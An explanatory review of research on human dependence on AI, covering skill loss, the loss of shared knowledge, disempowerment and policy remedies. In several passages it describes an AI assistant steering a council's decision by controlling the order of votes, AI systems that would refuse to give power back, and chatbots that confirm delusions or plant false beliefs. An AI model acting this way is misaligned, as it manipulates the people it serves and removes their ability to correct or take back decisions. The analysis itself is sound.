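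Some evidence supports the first steps. Del Rio-Chanona and others (2024), cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, found that people contributed less to Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, as they turned to AI for help. Lyu and others (2025) found a similar pattern on Wikipedia for subjects that ChatGPT covers well. These studies suggest that private advice displaces public sharing, but they don't show that programmers as a group know less.

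Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI also adds to general knowledge where a computer can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. They show that a steady supply of such knowledge keeps general knowledge from falling to zero. More accurate advice still lowers its long-run level, but the loss matters less the more AI discovers. The model also assumes that people can use all general knowledge, which may be less true of a proof that no human has worked through.

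Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out older people. Everyone in it belongs to a single generation, lives for one period and learns only for private gain. Real societies have grandmothers, retired surgeons and senior engineers who pass on what they know because they care about the people who depend on them, or about their own reputations. AI advice doesn't remove those motives. Even a few such people would keep general knowledge from reaching zero.

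The objection is stronger than it may look. Suppose older experts add 0.05 to X each period in the invented example, less than 2% of what everyone's effort adds without AI. With advice at a precision of 10, little other knowledge remains, so this small but dependable source raises the long-run payoff from 0.23 to 0.52, about what people had without AI.

But the older experts learned by making an effort when they were young, and if today's young people make much less, there will be fewer experts to teach in forty years. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Enrique Ide (2025) in which firms that automate entry-level work interrupt the passing of know-how from experts to novices. Robbins's grandmothers would give a society one or two more generations, and perhaps longer if it paid some people to learn in order to teach.

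### Pressure, shared errors and improving AI

People may also delegate because others do, even when AI does no better than they would. In Park and colleagues' model, delegation grows with the amount by which AI outperforms a person and with the share of work that everyone else delegates. They simulated 100 people, replacing 2% of them at each step with newcomers who started at the group's average skill. Skill stayed above 0.8 when AI was less than 80% as capable as a human expert, but fell to 0.16 when AI was 90% as capable. Starting newcomers at 0.5 instead slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

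Park and colleagues put the critical level of AI capability at about 85%, a figure that depends partly on chance variation between the simulated people. In their equations alone, as in Lambiotte's model, a fully skilled society remains stable as long as AI is worse than the best humans. In the simulations, chance variation pushes some people past the tipping point earlier, and the others follow. The critical level ranged from about 82% to 92% as they varied the other settings.

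Hila (2026), *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, attributes the shared loss to unchecked mistakes. Hila describes users who care most about how much they produce, trust fluent answers and put off looking for errors, and calls the stable habit that results "throughput lock-in". Hila argues that when many people behave this way, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by skipping checks whatever the others do, but everyone does worse than if all had checked. Suppose ten colleagues contribute to a report, and checking one AI-drafted section takes $30 of someone's time but saves each of the ten $10. If everyone checks a section, each gains $70. But anyone who skips a check saves $30 and loses only $10, so nobody checks. Hila's argument doesn't require anyone to lose a skill, and a workplace could avoid the problem by agreeing on a rule.

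A population can tip even if its members don't influence each other. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, each learner responds only to their own results, but many can pass their tipping points together if the same AI improves for all of them at once. More learners end up with no skill if they overestimate how good the AI is, a mistake that might resemble how people overestimate the time it saves. A better AI also delays the point at which a learner would have done better without it, so learners get that warning later.

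| Model | Foresight | Unaided skill | Effects on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambiotte | None; people copy | Grows with practice, fades with AI use | Example; AI work can lose value as it spreads |
| Frigerio and colleagues | None; people copy | The same, but can have a minimum level | The same |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | People consider only their own period | Not included; shared knowledge goes out of date | Effort adds to shared knowledge |
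| Park and colleagues | None; people respond to AI's lead and to others | Harder to regain the lower it falls | Social pressure; newcomers start at the average |
| Huang and Vishnoi | None; people respond to their own results | Grows with practice, fades with delegation | None |
| Hila | None; people respond to trust, errors and effort | Not included | Unchecked errors lower shared standards |

Nobody in these models foresees the collective result and acts to prevent it. Real professions sometimes do, for example by requiring years of training. But foresight alone wouldn't solve the problem in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, because a person who saw the decline coming would still gain nothing by being the only one to work harder.

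Park and colleagues come closest to testing a model of this kind against data on a whole population. They fitted their equation for skill to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and with three parameters it accounted for about 95% of the variation. But they used the spread of internet access as a proxy for delegation, so the fit isn't evidence about AI in particular. Scores could also have fallen for other reasons, such as curriculum changes or the pandemic. A gradual decline can't confirm a tipping point that no country is known to have crossed, and Park and colleagues call the critical level a hypothesis.

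Frigerio and colleagues suggest a more direct test. In a population that has settled down, if AI use can wipe out skill completely, the gap in average skill between people who work alone and AI users should equal

variance of skill / [x(1 − x)]

If 40% of people used AI and the variance of their unaided skill was 0.06, the gap should be 0.25. Researchers could check this by testing a representative sample once without AI and asking how they usually work. A different gap would suggest that people's skills differ mainly for reasons other than AI, or that the population is still changing.

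## Would widespread dependence be an irreversible loss of human control?

Widespread dependence on AI would not by itself end human control. People already depend on doctors and power grids, and they stay in control because somebody can notice a bad outcome, judge the alternatives and take the decision back. AI could weaken all three abilities at once, and there are early signs that it sometimes weakens the first two. But habit alone probably couldn't make the loss of control irreversible. Someone or something would also have to be able to refuse when people asked for the decision back.

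### What it takes to be in control

Ruth couldn't read her lab results before she had an AI assistant either, so she relied on her doctor. If a treatment fails, she notices because she feels ill. She can get a second opinion or refuse the treatment, so she controls the decision without knowing any medicine. She also depends on a power grid that she can't choose, but everyone notices a power cut, engineers can compare the operator with others, and a government can replace the operator.

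People can stay in control of a task they can't do. *Who's in Charge?*, the analysis of conversations with Claude, gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The paper counts a lost skill as disempowering only if people needed that skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them.

Doctors could abuse their power, because they control access to medicines and shape what patients understand about their own health. Training, professional ethics and the law restrain them. So far, the law restrains AI less. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) describes gaps in legal liability for AI agents, especially in the liability of the companies that develop the models.

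Legislators could close those gaps, but another difference would remain. The colleague who gives a second opinion, the expert witness and the medical regulator all know medicine, which is why Ruth doesn't have to. If they too relied on AI for their judgement, she would depend on something that nobody could check. This is also the best answer to the objection that delegating to AI is just ordinary specialisation, because when Ruth takes her car to a mechanic, there is still a person who understands how the brakes work.

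People can also lose control while keeping the legal right to decide. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that people may keep nominal authority over decisions they approve without scrutiny, particularly when work passes through a chain of AI agents. A company might even keep a person in the chain mainly to take the blame. Asking that person to approve more steps could make matters worse, because people who get too many requests start to approve them automatically. The paper also notes that some actions are harder to undo than others. Ruth can revise a draft but can't unsend an email, so her control over the email depends on what she does before it goes out.

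The hardest part of regaining control may be noticing a bad outcome. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI agents promise a life free from friction* (2026), fluent answers that omit their uncertainty and reasoning can give users false certainty. Far fewer people in a town would notice a slanted answer about a bond measure than would notice a power cut.

### Who can still outvote whom?

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, use social choice theory to propose a way to measure whether groups of people are still deciding things. Social choice theory is the study of collective decision processes (*Social Choice Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Their basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a group that can settle a question whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is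 minimal if removing any single member would end that power.

Take an invented town council with five seats that decides by majority. Any three members can settle a question, which makes ten minimal coalitions. Suppose the council then gives some of its seats to AI systems:

| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
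| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

When AI holds two seats, the three people can still overrule it, but only if they all agree. When it holds three, the two remaining people can't pass anything without an AI vote. Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway *AI enfranchisement*. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. In this example there are always ten minimal coalitions of three members, and only their membership changes.

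In *human disenfranchisement*, people lose their part in decisions. If the council cut itself to three seats, all held by people, every coalition would still consist of people, but two people could now make decisions that used to require three.

The third pathway, *agenda control*, is harder to see because the AI has no vote and only shapes the options. Suppose all five members are human again and must choose between a library, a car park and housing for an empty site. Their rankings are:

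- two members: library, car park, housing
- two members: car park, housing, library
- one member: housing, library, car park

Suppose a council is choosing between a library, a car park and housing. The library beats the car park by 3 votes to 2, the car park beats housing by 4 to 1, and housing beats the library by 3 to 2. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins. An AI assistant that sets the order of votes can therefore choose the result, even though people cast every vote.

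If one option would beat each of the others, the order makes no difference, and the assistant would have to leave that option off the list to change the result. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) connects this exclusion to non-imposition, a standard requirement in social choice theory that a group be able to choose any alternative. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people wouldn't know about the options they never saw. Someone who counted only votes would still find ten all-human coalitions on this council, so an audit would also have to record who drew up the options.

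In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be one AI system, but it could also be a human dictator or, if the definition is taken literally, a council of five people who must all agree, since only all five together can decide anything. The end state therefore indicates lost human control only when the coalition consists of AI.

The mathematics doesn't show that people could never leave a state of widespread dependence, but Boudreaux gives practical reasons why they might not. AI systems in charge would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be expensive and complicated.

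### Signs in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence about whether AI already affects people's ability to notice and judge. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, worked on it with two researchers at Anthropic. They used AI models to grade 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her own values.

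Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. Examples are a chatbot that confirms a user's delusion, a user who asks it to judge whether her partner is a bad person, and a user who has it write every message to him. The most common severe kind was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared at a severe level in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If people had a hundred million chatbot conversations a day, 76,000 of them would be of this kind.

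The risk was highest in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, and someone who regrets following advice may never go back to say so.

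Users' ratings are more worrying than how often these conversations occur. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Users who had acted on advice and regretted it were less approving. This kind of harm may therefore keep people from noticing it. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the reason is unclear, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed.

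None of this shows that people have lost control. A user who regrets a message has noticed the problem and can write the next one herself. A mistaken belief that felt like her own would be harder to recover from. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) is about such beliefs. Under its definition, belief offloading occurs when an AI's answer helps to cause a belief, the person acts or reasons on it, and the belief lasts and guides what she does later.

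In one of their examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. She keeps shopping there and comes to see herself as a Waitrose shopper, though the cheaper Aldi would have suited her and her friends better. If the chatbot had instead listed prices and distances, she would have delegated only the search and judged for herself which shop to use.

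When Ruth copies a list of judges, she delegates one decision. If she kept believing those judges were the best candidates and recommended them to her neighbours, she would be offloading a belief. She might then see no reason to ask where the belief came from.

Guingrich and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens, but they note that most users rely on a few chatbots, so an update to one of them could move many people's beliefs in the same direction. If ten thousand voters each misread a bond measure in their own way, many of their mistakes cancel out, but the mistakes add up if they all get the same slanted summary.

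### How hard would it be to go back?

"Irreversible" can mean several things, and the case for worrying about habit depends on which one is meant.

A loss of control is *costly* to reverse if some people can still do the work, but going back would take money, time or a period of poor results. It is *generational* if nobody with the skill is left, so people would have to rebuild it from records and by trial and error before they could teach it. It is *absolute* if people could do nothing to restore control.

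Habit and fading skill mostly lead to losses that are hard to reverse but not permanent. Workers in Caosun and Aral's model always regain their skill if they practise, and the dependent population in Lambiotte's model goes back to unaided work if AI becomes unattractive enough. Skills could plausibly be lost between generations where experts retire and no one replaces them. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to take over the narrow, repetitive tasks through which junior staff now learn, which would leave fewer people able to oversee it later. The models of Battu and of Acemoglu and colleagues can produce a permanent loss of skill or knowledge, but only under strong assumptions about how people relearn or respond to incentives.

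No one in any of these models can stop people from trying to take decisions back. The loss of control would probably be absolute only if someone could, for example because an AI system, or a small group that owned it, controlled the police and the power supply. Kulveit and colleagues describe such a loss as coming more from the economy and the state than from habit.

Habit could still turn a loss of control that is difficult to reverse into one that is impossible to reverse. Suppose AI runs a town's waterworks, people would need five years to learn to run them, and the town can manage for three days without water. People would have to learn before switching off the AI, relying on it for water in the meantime. This is difficult but possible as long as whoever controls the AI cooperates. If they refuse, the town can't regain control of its waterworks.

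*human empowerment in an ai society* describes this danger as a spiral in which people who lose influence over a system also lose the ability to change it. This is a reasonable account of how dependence might become permanent, but nobody has observed such a spiral with AI.

### Why keep a skill that nobody uses?

It can be worth paying to avoid a loss that might be hard to reverse, even if the loss probably won't matter. Suppose a hospital lets AI schedule its operations. Next year, there is a 90% chance that the AI works as intended and its schedule is worth $100,000 to the hospital, and a 10% chance that it goes wrong and the schedule is worth nothing. Staff could produce a schedule worth $60,000 by hand, but only if they stay in practice this year, which costs $4,000.

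A hospital that had to fix next year's plan today would choose the AI, because the AI's schedule is worth $90,000 on average and the staff's is worth $60,000. It would then see no reason to spend $4,000 keeping staff in practice. But the hospital will find out whether the AI has gone wrong before it has to rely on next year's schedule, and staff who are still in practice could take over. They would save $60,000 in the one case out of ten where the AI fails, so keeping them in practice is worth $6,000 on average, more than the $4,000 it costs. In the other nine cases the hospital never uses the skill, and the $4,000 could look like a waste.

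Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. They showed that when a step is irreversible and better information is coming, losing the chance to reconsider is a reason against taking the step, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

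Staying in practice is worth much less to a hospital that often can't tell when the AI has gone wrong. If the hospital would notice only half the time, the value falls to $3,000, which is less than the cost. An impatient manager who gives next year only 60% of the weight of this year would value the skill at $3,600 and let it go. A manager who ignored the half of the loss that fell on patients would also let it go.

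The example is about keeping a fallback and doesn't imply that the hospital should delay using AI. Delay can also do irreversible harm, such as a death that a better schedule would have prevented.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers, describing the feedback that makes each problem worse but not the feedback that might limit it. When a technology threatens people's livelihoods or freedom, they often organise against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The workers now at risk include many skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were.

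Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. That would make a global and permanent loss of control less likely. For example, a country that kept its own surgeons and engineers could help its neighbours retrain theirs. Fear of advanced AI could also change how people develop it before it arrives.

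This is a good argument against treating disempowerment as inevitable. It is less reassuring about habitual delegation, because people are more likely to protest when they lose their jobs than when an assistant saves them ten minutes. Jedlička notes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Resistance may also become less effective over time. Qureshi reports an argument that economic disempowerment weakens people's ability to resist. A strike, for example, puts little pressure on an employer who no longer needs the strikers. Jedlička accepts that people could still lose control permanently, and that past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee another.

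*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether people could simply deal with the problems as they emerge. They could if the loss were visible and reversible, even if reversing it were difficult. But when a skill disappears because experts retire, as in the earlier example of a profession, testing the remaining experts gives little warning.

Boudreaux suggests watching trends instead, such as how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. These trends would help, though they can be ambiguous. People might override an AI less often because it had improved or because they had stopped checking.

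Competition between AI companies gives people some control over which AI they use, but much less over whether they use one at all. It discourages companies from giving bad advice only if customers can recognise that advice and leave. In *Who's in Charge?*, users tended to approve of conversations that might distort their beliefs or judgement, so a company that competed for their approval could end up giving them more of those conversations.

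### What if AI decides better?

In most of the models where people lose skill, they can also end up producing less. That loss disappears once AI is good enough. In the earlier example of a tipping point, full dependence raises output once α, AI's own contribution, exceeds 1.5. In Lambiotte's model, dependent workers produce more than the experts did once the benefit of AI-assisted work exceeds 1, provided such work doesn't lose value as it spreads. But in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the loss shrinks only if AI also supplies general knowledge.

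People might be richer and healthier than ever and still have lost control, because they couldn't change what AI was doing or for whom. A better AI doesn't necessarily make the hospital staff's scheduling skill less valuable as a fallback. If a working AI's schedule were worth $1 million instead of $100,000, the skill would still be worth $6,000, because it matters only when the AI goes wrong. The skill would lose its value if the AI hardly ever failed, or if even a faulty AI did better than the staff. The hospital would then need a reason other than better schedules to value control.

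*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people shouldn't assume handing decisions to AI is bad. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursued what people wanted, might handle hard problems much better. People might then have more effective control over their situation, and refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

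This argument is persuasive for many single decisions. If an assistant reads lab results more accurately than Ruth's doctor, she has good reason to rely on it, and insisting on a worse reading would not make her freer. The collective case is harder. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by thezvi, describes a baseline scenario in which people voluntarily give AI more and more power, even if each system is successfully aligned to its user and developer. Ruth's assistant and her neighbours' assistants can each serve their own users faithfully without any of them looking after the town.

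A society can also delegate decisions to AI without giving up the power to take them back. *human empowerment in an ai society* describes a hypothetical democracy that votes to let an excellent AI judge its court cases, and then lets AI run its economy, banks and foreign relations because the results are better. The voters may or may not regret these choices, but if they can't reverse them, they have also made them for future generations.

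Someone who trusts the AI's judgement in everything might reply that the AI would also know best when people should take a decision back. That could be true, but people could confirm it only if they had kept enough judgement of their own.

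## Which interventions would work, according to these models?

The right intervention depends on why people delegate too much. In the simplest models they don't, because each person foresees what delegation will do to her skill, keeps to her plans and affects nobody else. She would not benefit from a rule that stops her delegating. When one of those conditions fails, the intervention has to address that failure. For example, showing people how little time AI saves them might help if they are misinformed, but it would not help a worker whose manager decides how much she delegates.

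| What goes wrong | Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: people foresee the loss and bear all of it | None | Few people are likely to fit this description | None |
| People are misinformed | Show them their own times and unaided results | People overestimate the time AI saves | Time spent on testing |
| People can't keep to their plans | Locks, defaults, a charge | Limits on social media reduced its use | A charge also hits people without the problem |
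| Employers are impatient | Judge managers on their staff's skill; make skills portable | Theory only | Lower output at first |
| People affect one another | A charge, a cap on accuracy, support for shared knowledge | People share less on public sites, but no trial of a remedy | Worse or dearer advice now |
| People couldn't take a decision back | Regular practice, minimum human participation | Pilots largely kept their manual skills | Staff time |

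### When a rule would make people worse off

In the earlier example of an improving AI, an expert ends up producing a fifth less than before, but by her own valuation she gains about a third of a percent over her lifetime. A law against delegating would raise her long-run output but leave her slightly worse off. It would hurt a complete novice with the same discount rate much more, because the novice values delegating everything at 2.08 and learning at only 0.83.

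Caosun and Aral argue that raising awareness of skill loss, a common recommendation, wouldn't change the behavior of people who already know about the danger. A worker whose promotion depends on this quarter's output, for example, may deliberately let her skills decline. But this argument assumes that people forecast accurately, and in the experiments on small tasks, people expected AI to save them far more time than it did. Informing people takes little effort, so it makes sense to try it before anything stronger.

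### People who can't keep to their plans

Gruber and Köszegi's argument for a higher cigarette tax also applies to delegating to AI. If a person ignores part of the harm she does to her future self, a charge equal to that part makes her behave as though she had counted all of it. For the earlier worker whose skill is worth as much in delegated work as in her own, each unit of work she delegates lowers her later output by 0.75. Because of present bias, she counts only 0.525 of this 0.75, so the right charge is 0.225 per unit. When α, AI's own contribution, is 0.7, this charge makes her stop delegating, and her lifetime output rises from 9.88 to the 10 she would have had without AI. The government can return the money to her as a fixed sum, so the charge needn't make her poorer.

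A single charge works poorly when people differ in self-control. Suppose α is 1. A worker without the bias would delegate 12.5% of her work, and the charge cuts that to about 1%. She loses 0.13 of lifetime output, as much as a biased worker gains. If half of all workers have the bias, the full charge therefore has no net benefit, while a charge half as large removes half of the harm. The social media data suggest that people vary widely in self-control.

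A lock that people choose avoids this problem, because anyone who doesn't need it can ignore it. Most participants in the social media experiment set limits on their own use and kept them. It is less clear that anyone would sell such a lock. *Private Paternalism the Commitment Puzzle and Model Free Equilibrium* (2018) points out that private institutions have many rules, such as compulsory retirement benefits, that force people to do what they might otherwise put off, but the institutions don't advertise these rules. Limits on AI may be more likely to come from school rules or company policies than from products people buy.

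People can also set strict rules for themselves. Dong (2025), in *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, adds present bias to Becker and Murphy's model and studies a person who treats some level of past use as a line she must not cross. As long as she stays below it, she expects to go on using little. If she crosses it, she expects to give up restraint for good, which makes restraint worthwhile today. Without such a line, she reasons that she will overindulge tomorrow whatever she does today, so she may as well start now. Dong finds that a person with low past use needs such a rule to avoid heavy use, but that a person with heavy past use remains a heavy user even with one. An unexpected shock can push her over a line that permits moderate use, but not over a line set at complete abstinence.

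If the same reasoning holds for delegation, Ruth would do better to write every awkward email herself than to let the assistant write three a week, and better to start in March than in October. She would also have to know that she has a self-control problem.

Fudenberg and Levine model AI as a temptation that takes effort to resist. They suggest training rules and staged access, under which people build a skill before they can use AI for it. In their model, such a rule does not make skilled workers worse off, because they never want to use AI. This result depends on the assumption that AI does worse than a skilled person, which is already false for many kinds of work. They also note that AI can strengthen the incentive to learn where it makes expertise more valuable. A delay would be harder to justify in those cases.

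A gentler approach is to change the assistant's default behaviour. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose "critical AI feedback", in which the assistant sometimes asks the user to think before it answers. For example, it might ask what the user wants from a dish before giving a recipe. Developers could get this behaviour with a standing instruction to the model. But Chalkidis and Søgaard doubt that companies have any financial reason to discourage heavy use, so they also want public information campaigns and regulation.

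The evidence on such designs is encouraging for learners. In the school trial of AI tutoring, which the newsletter Forked Lightning also describes, hints did far less harm than answers. Letting learners decide when to get help seems to work less well. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes students who could click to reveal a move whenever they liked. They used the help in ways that made the task too easy to learn from, and many said they enjoyed the task less.

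For office workers, the evidence comes from Kewenig and colleagues' test of the goal-setting interface. The interface improved people's documents but made the AI seem less helpful, so a company competing for good ratings might remove it. Participants used AI to write both documents, so the experiment can't show whether the extra effort protects their ability to write without AI.

Wei and Zhou (2026), in *Cognitive Delegation in Childhood*, separate uses of AI that keep a child actively thinking from uses that replace the thinking. The child in their model is present-biased, and only the second kind of use counts as delegation. A time limit or a tax on subscriptions would treat AI used as a tutor the same as AI used as a ghostwriter. A teacher can sometimes tell the two apart by asking a pupil to explain an answer, but a tax office can't.

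### Managers who will have moved on

When a manager decides how much a worker delegates to AI, a restriction on the worker's side is useless. Caosun and Aral suggest judging managers on what their staff can do several years later and tying part of the managers' pay to that, much as companies make executives wait for their shares.

The manager's horizon may have to be much longer. In the earlier example, a manager with a three-year horizon reduces the worker's lifetime value from 10 to 9.82. With a five-year horizon, he has her delegate 10% of her work, and her lifetime value is 9.95. He has to look almost eight years ahead for her to be no worse off than without AI. Few companies would wait that long to decide a bonus, and a manager who knew the date of the skills test might train people for the test.

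Better training also helps. When skill is worth as much in delegated work as in unaided work, the range of α in which a worker ends up producing less than before has a width of

2/(1 + κ/σ)

as long as she doesn't delegate everything and her potential skill is 1. If she relearns at three times the rate at which the decision-maker discounts the future, the width is 0.5. At ten times, it is 0.18. Caosun and Aral recommend regular practice without AI, like the manual flying that pilots do between automated flights.

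Employers can also redesign the work so that a good result depends on the worker's judgement. Law associates might draft their own analysis before they see the AI's version, or a radiology system might clear routine scans and send the ambiguous ones to a radiologist. Caosun and Aral expect most of these designs to reduce output somewhat at first, so an impatient manager will avoid them. The manager won't see the mistake in output figures, because AI raises output early on whether or not workers are losing skill. To detect the loss, a company would have to test people without AI now and then, or ask them to explain their work.

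Workers with portable skills have some power to insist on this, because they can easily leave, and replacing them may cost more than accommodating them. Policies that make it easier to change jobs, such as creating qualifications that many employers recognise, would strengthen their position. Caosun and Aral propose testing the effect of managers' time horizons by randomly giving some managers short-term bonuses and others multi-year targets. Until someone runs that experiment, the case for these remedies rests on the model.

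### Getting one person back across a tipping point

The earlier example, with α at 1.125 and a tipping point at a skill of 0.5, can show how strong an intervention needs to be. A person with no skill delegates everything, produces 0.625 and stays there.

A charge of t on each unit of delegated work has the same effect on her choices as lowering α by t. The tipping point moves from 0.5 to

4(0.125 − t)

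which reaches zero when t is 0.125. Above that, full delegation is no longer a resting point, and even someone with no skill begins to take work back. For a person who delegates everything, this charge comes to a fifth of what she produces.

A complete pause instead raises the person's skill without changing the tipping point. After t years of working alone, her skill is 1 − e^(−0.1t), so she reaches the tipping point of 0.5 after 6.9 years. If the pause ends before then, she goes back to delegating everything.

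| Intervention | Skill when a pause ends | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent charge of 0.13 | – | She stops delegating after about 96 years |
| Permanent charge of 0.25 | – | She stops delegating after about 22 years |
| Five-year pause | 0.39 | She delegates everything again about 34 years later |
| Eight-year pause | 0.55 | She stops delegating about 53 years later |
| Five-year pause, then a permanent charge of 0.05 | 0.39 | She stops delegating about 46 years later |

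A charge just above 0.125 therefore works in theory but achieves almost nothing within a career. Doubling that charge makes a real difference. The small charge in the last row succeeds because it lowers the tipping point to 0.3, which she has already passed when the pause ends. Better teaching would also help, since if she relearned twice as fast during the pause, it would need to last only three and a half years.

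All of this leaves her worse off at her own discount rate. A pause just long enough to reach the tipping point cuts the value of her remaining life's work from 2.08 to 0.86. A much more patient person would think the learning worthwhile. Imposing the pause makes sense only if she is misjudging her interests or if other people gain enough from her skill. For a beginner who hasn't yet used AI, staged access amounts to the same pause, with the same loss.

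She loses much less under a rule that requires some regular practice, but the rule also achieves less. Suppose she must do at least a fifth of her work herself. Her output drops by 7% at first, but the loss shrinks to under 1% as she learns. Over her lifetime she loses about 6%. Her skill settles at 0.2, and whether that is any use in an emergency depends on the job. If the rule required more than half, her skill would pass the tipping point and she would choose to do more than the rule required.

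Required practice can fail to maintain the skills it is meant to protect. At airlines, the closest real example, pilots kept their manual skills better than their ability to diagnose failures. A hospital that wanted its staff to be able to schedule operations would have to let them work out a schedule from scratch now and then, because checking the AI's version wouldn't exercise the same skill.

### Changing a whole population

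When people copy one another, helping them relearn has more effect than slowing their loss of skill. In Lambiotte's model, faster relearning raises the threshold of return, the benefit of AI-assisted work below which a dependent population goes back to unaided work. If the benefit is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.32, a charge on AI use would have to exceed 0.28, nearly half the benefit, to bring people back. If training doubled the speed of relearning, the threshold would rise to 0.49 and a charge of just over 0.11 would be enough. The government could drop the charge once everyone had returned, because a population of experts doesn't take up AI at a benefit of 0.6.

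Tools that keep users engaged with their work slow the loss of skill but don't change the threshold of return. If people forget half as fast, a temporary price cut must last about 21 time units, rather than about 16, to lock a population in. Lambiotte therefore expects such tools to make lock-in less likely but no easier to undo, so they are useful mainly while most people still have their skills.

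In a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, very accurate AI advice erodes the general knowledge that people share. According to MIT's summary of the model, the best policy is to start with a temporary moratorium on AI agents, so that people can rebuild this knowledge above its tipping point, and then permanently cap the accuracy of AI advice at the level that is best in the long run.

The earlier invented example of this model shows who would pay. Suppose AI advice has a precision of 6 and the cap would lower it to 2. These are the payoffs for successive generations under each policy:

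| Generation | No policy | Cap at 2 | One-generation moratorium, then cap at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The moratorium reduces the first generation's payoff by more than two fifths and gives the second generation the full benefit immediately. The cap alone works more slowly but takes much less from the first generation. In this example general knowledge can always recover, so a moratorium is unnecessary. If people respond to incentives strongly enough for knowledge to collapse, a cap may not be enough. A moratorium could also come too late if knowledge had already fallen below the level from which people would rebuild it without AI.

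A cap on accuracy would be very hard to justify or enforce. Ruth would have to accept a worse reading of her lab results than the software could give, so that other people would keep learning medicine, and some patients would die as a result. A regulator would also have to measure accuracy across millions of kinds of question, and users and companies would want to evade the limit. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, people quickly looked for ways around the ban, and they would have more reason to evade a cap on more accurate software.

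Making shared knowledge easier to find and use has no such drawback. MIT reports that in this model it makes people unambiguously better off, because good public forums and open repositories spread what people know and give them more reason to learn. It also reports that AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it where learning depends less on incentives, as in professions with compulsory training. Brookings reports that companies are hiring fewer junior workers because AI now does the routine work that used to train them. Governments could help fund junior posts or pay experienced people to teach. A company that trains beginners can't be sure of keeping them, so it has an incentive to leave the training to others. A subsidy could correct that, but it would cost public money, and some of it would go to companies that would have hired the beginners anyway.

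### Why taking your data with you isn't enough

If Ruth could move her whole history to another assistant, including her tone, contacts and insurance policies, she could leave a company that raised its prices or treated her badly. Data portability is worth supporting for that reason, but it would not help her manage without an assistant, because she would then need to be able to write the emails herself. In Lambiotte's model, giving up AI is hard only because the user has lost skill, and it gets harder the longer she has used AI.

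Portability could even increase dependence if it made companies compete harder and so made assistants cheaper or better. In the example with a tipping point at 0.5, an improvement worth 0.05 per unit of work raises α to 1.175 and moves the tipping point to 0.7. A person with a skill of 0.6, who had been returning to doing her own work, would now end up delegating all of it. She would be better off by her own standards. Whether the policy counted as a success would depend on whether it was judged by prices or by how easily people could do without AI.

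### Keeping people able to take over

A charge or a lock changes how much people delegate, but neither ensures that a town or a hospital could run its affairs without AI if it had to. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes decisions, such as those on elections, weapons and critical infrastructure. In the earlier five-seat council, for example, limiting AI systems to two seats would prevent them from passing anything by themselves. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could include the make-up of coalitions that can pass decisions among the AI risks it measures.

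A quota for human participation is easy to write and to satisfy on paper, because people who approve whatever the AI proposes still count as participants. A quota for votes also doesn't affect who draws up the options. Where AI decides better than people, the human members may make the decisions worse.

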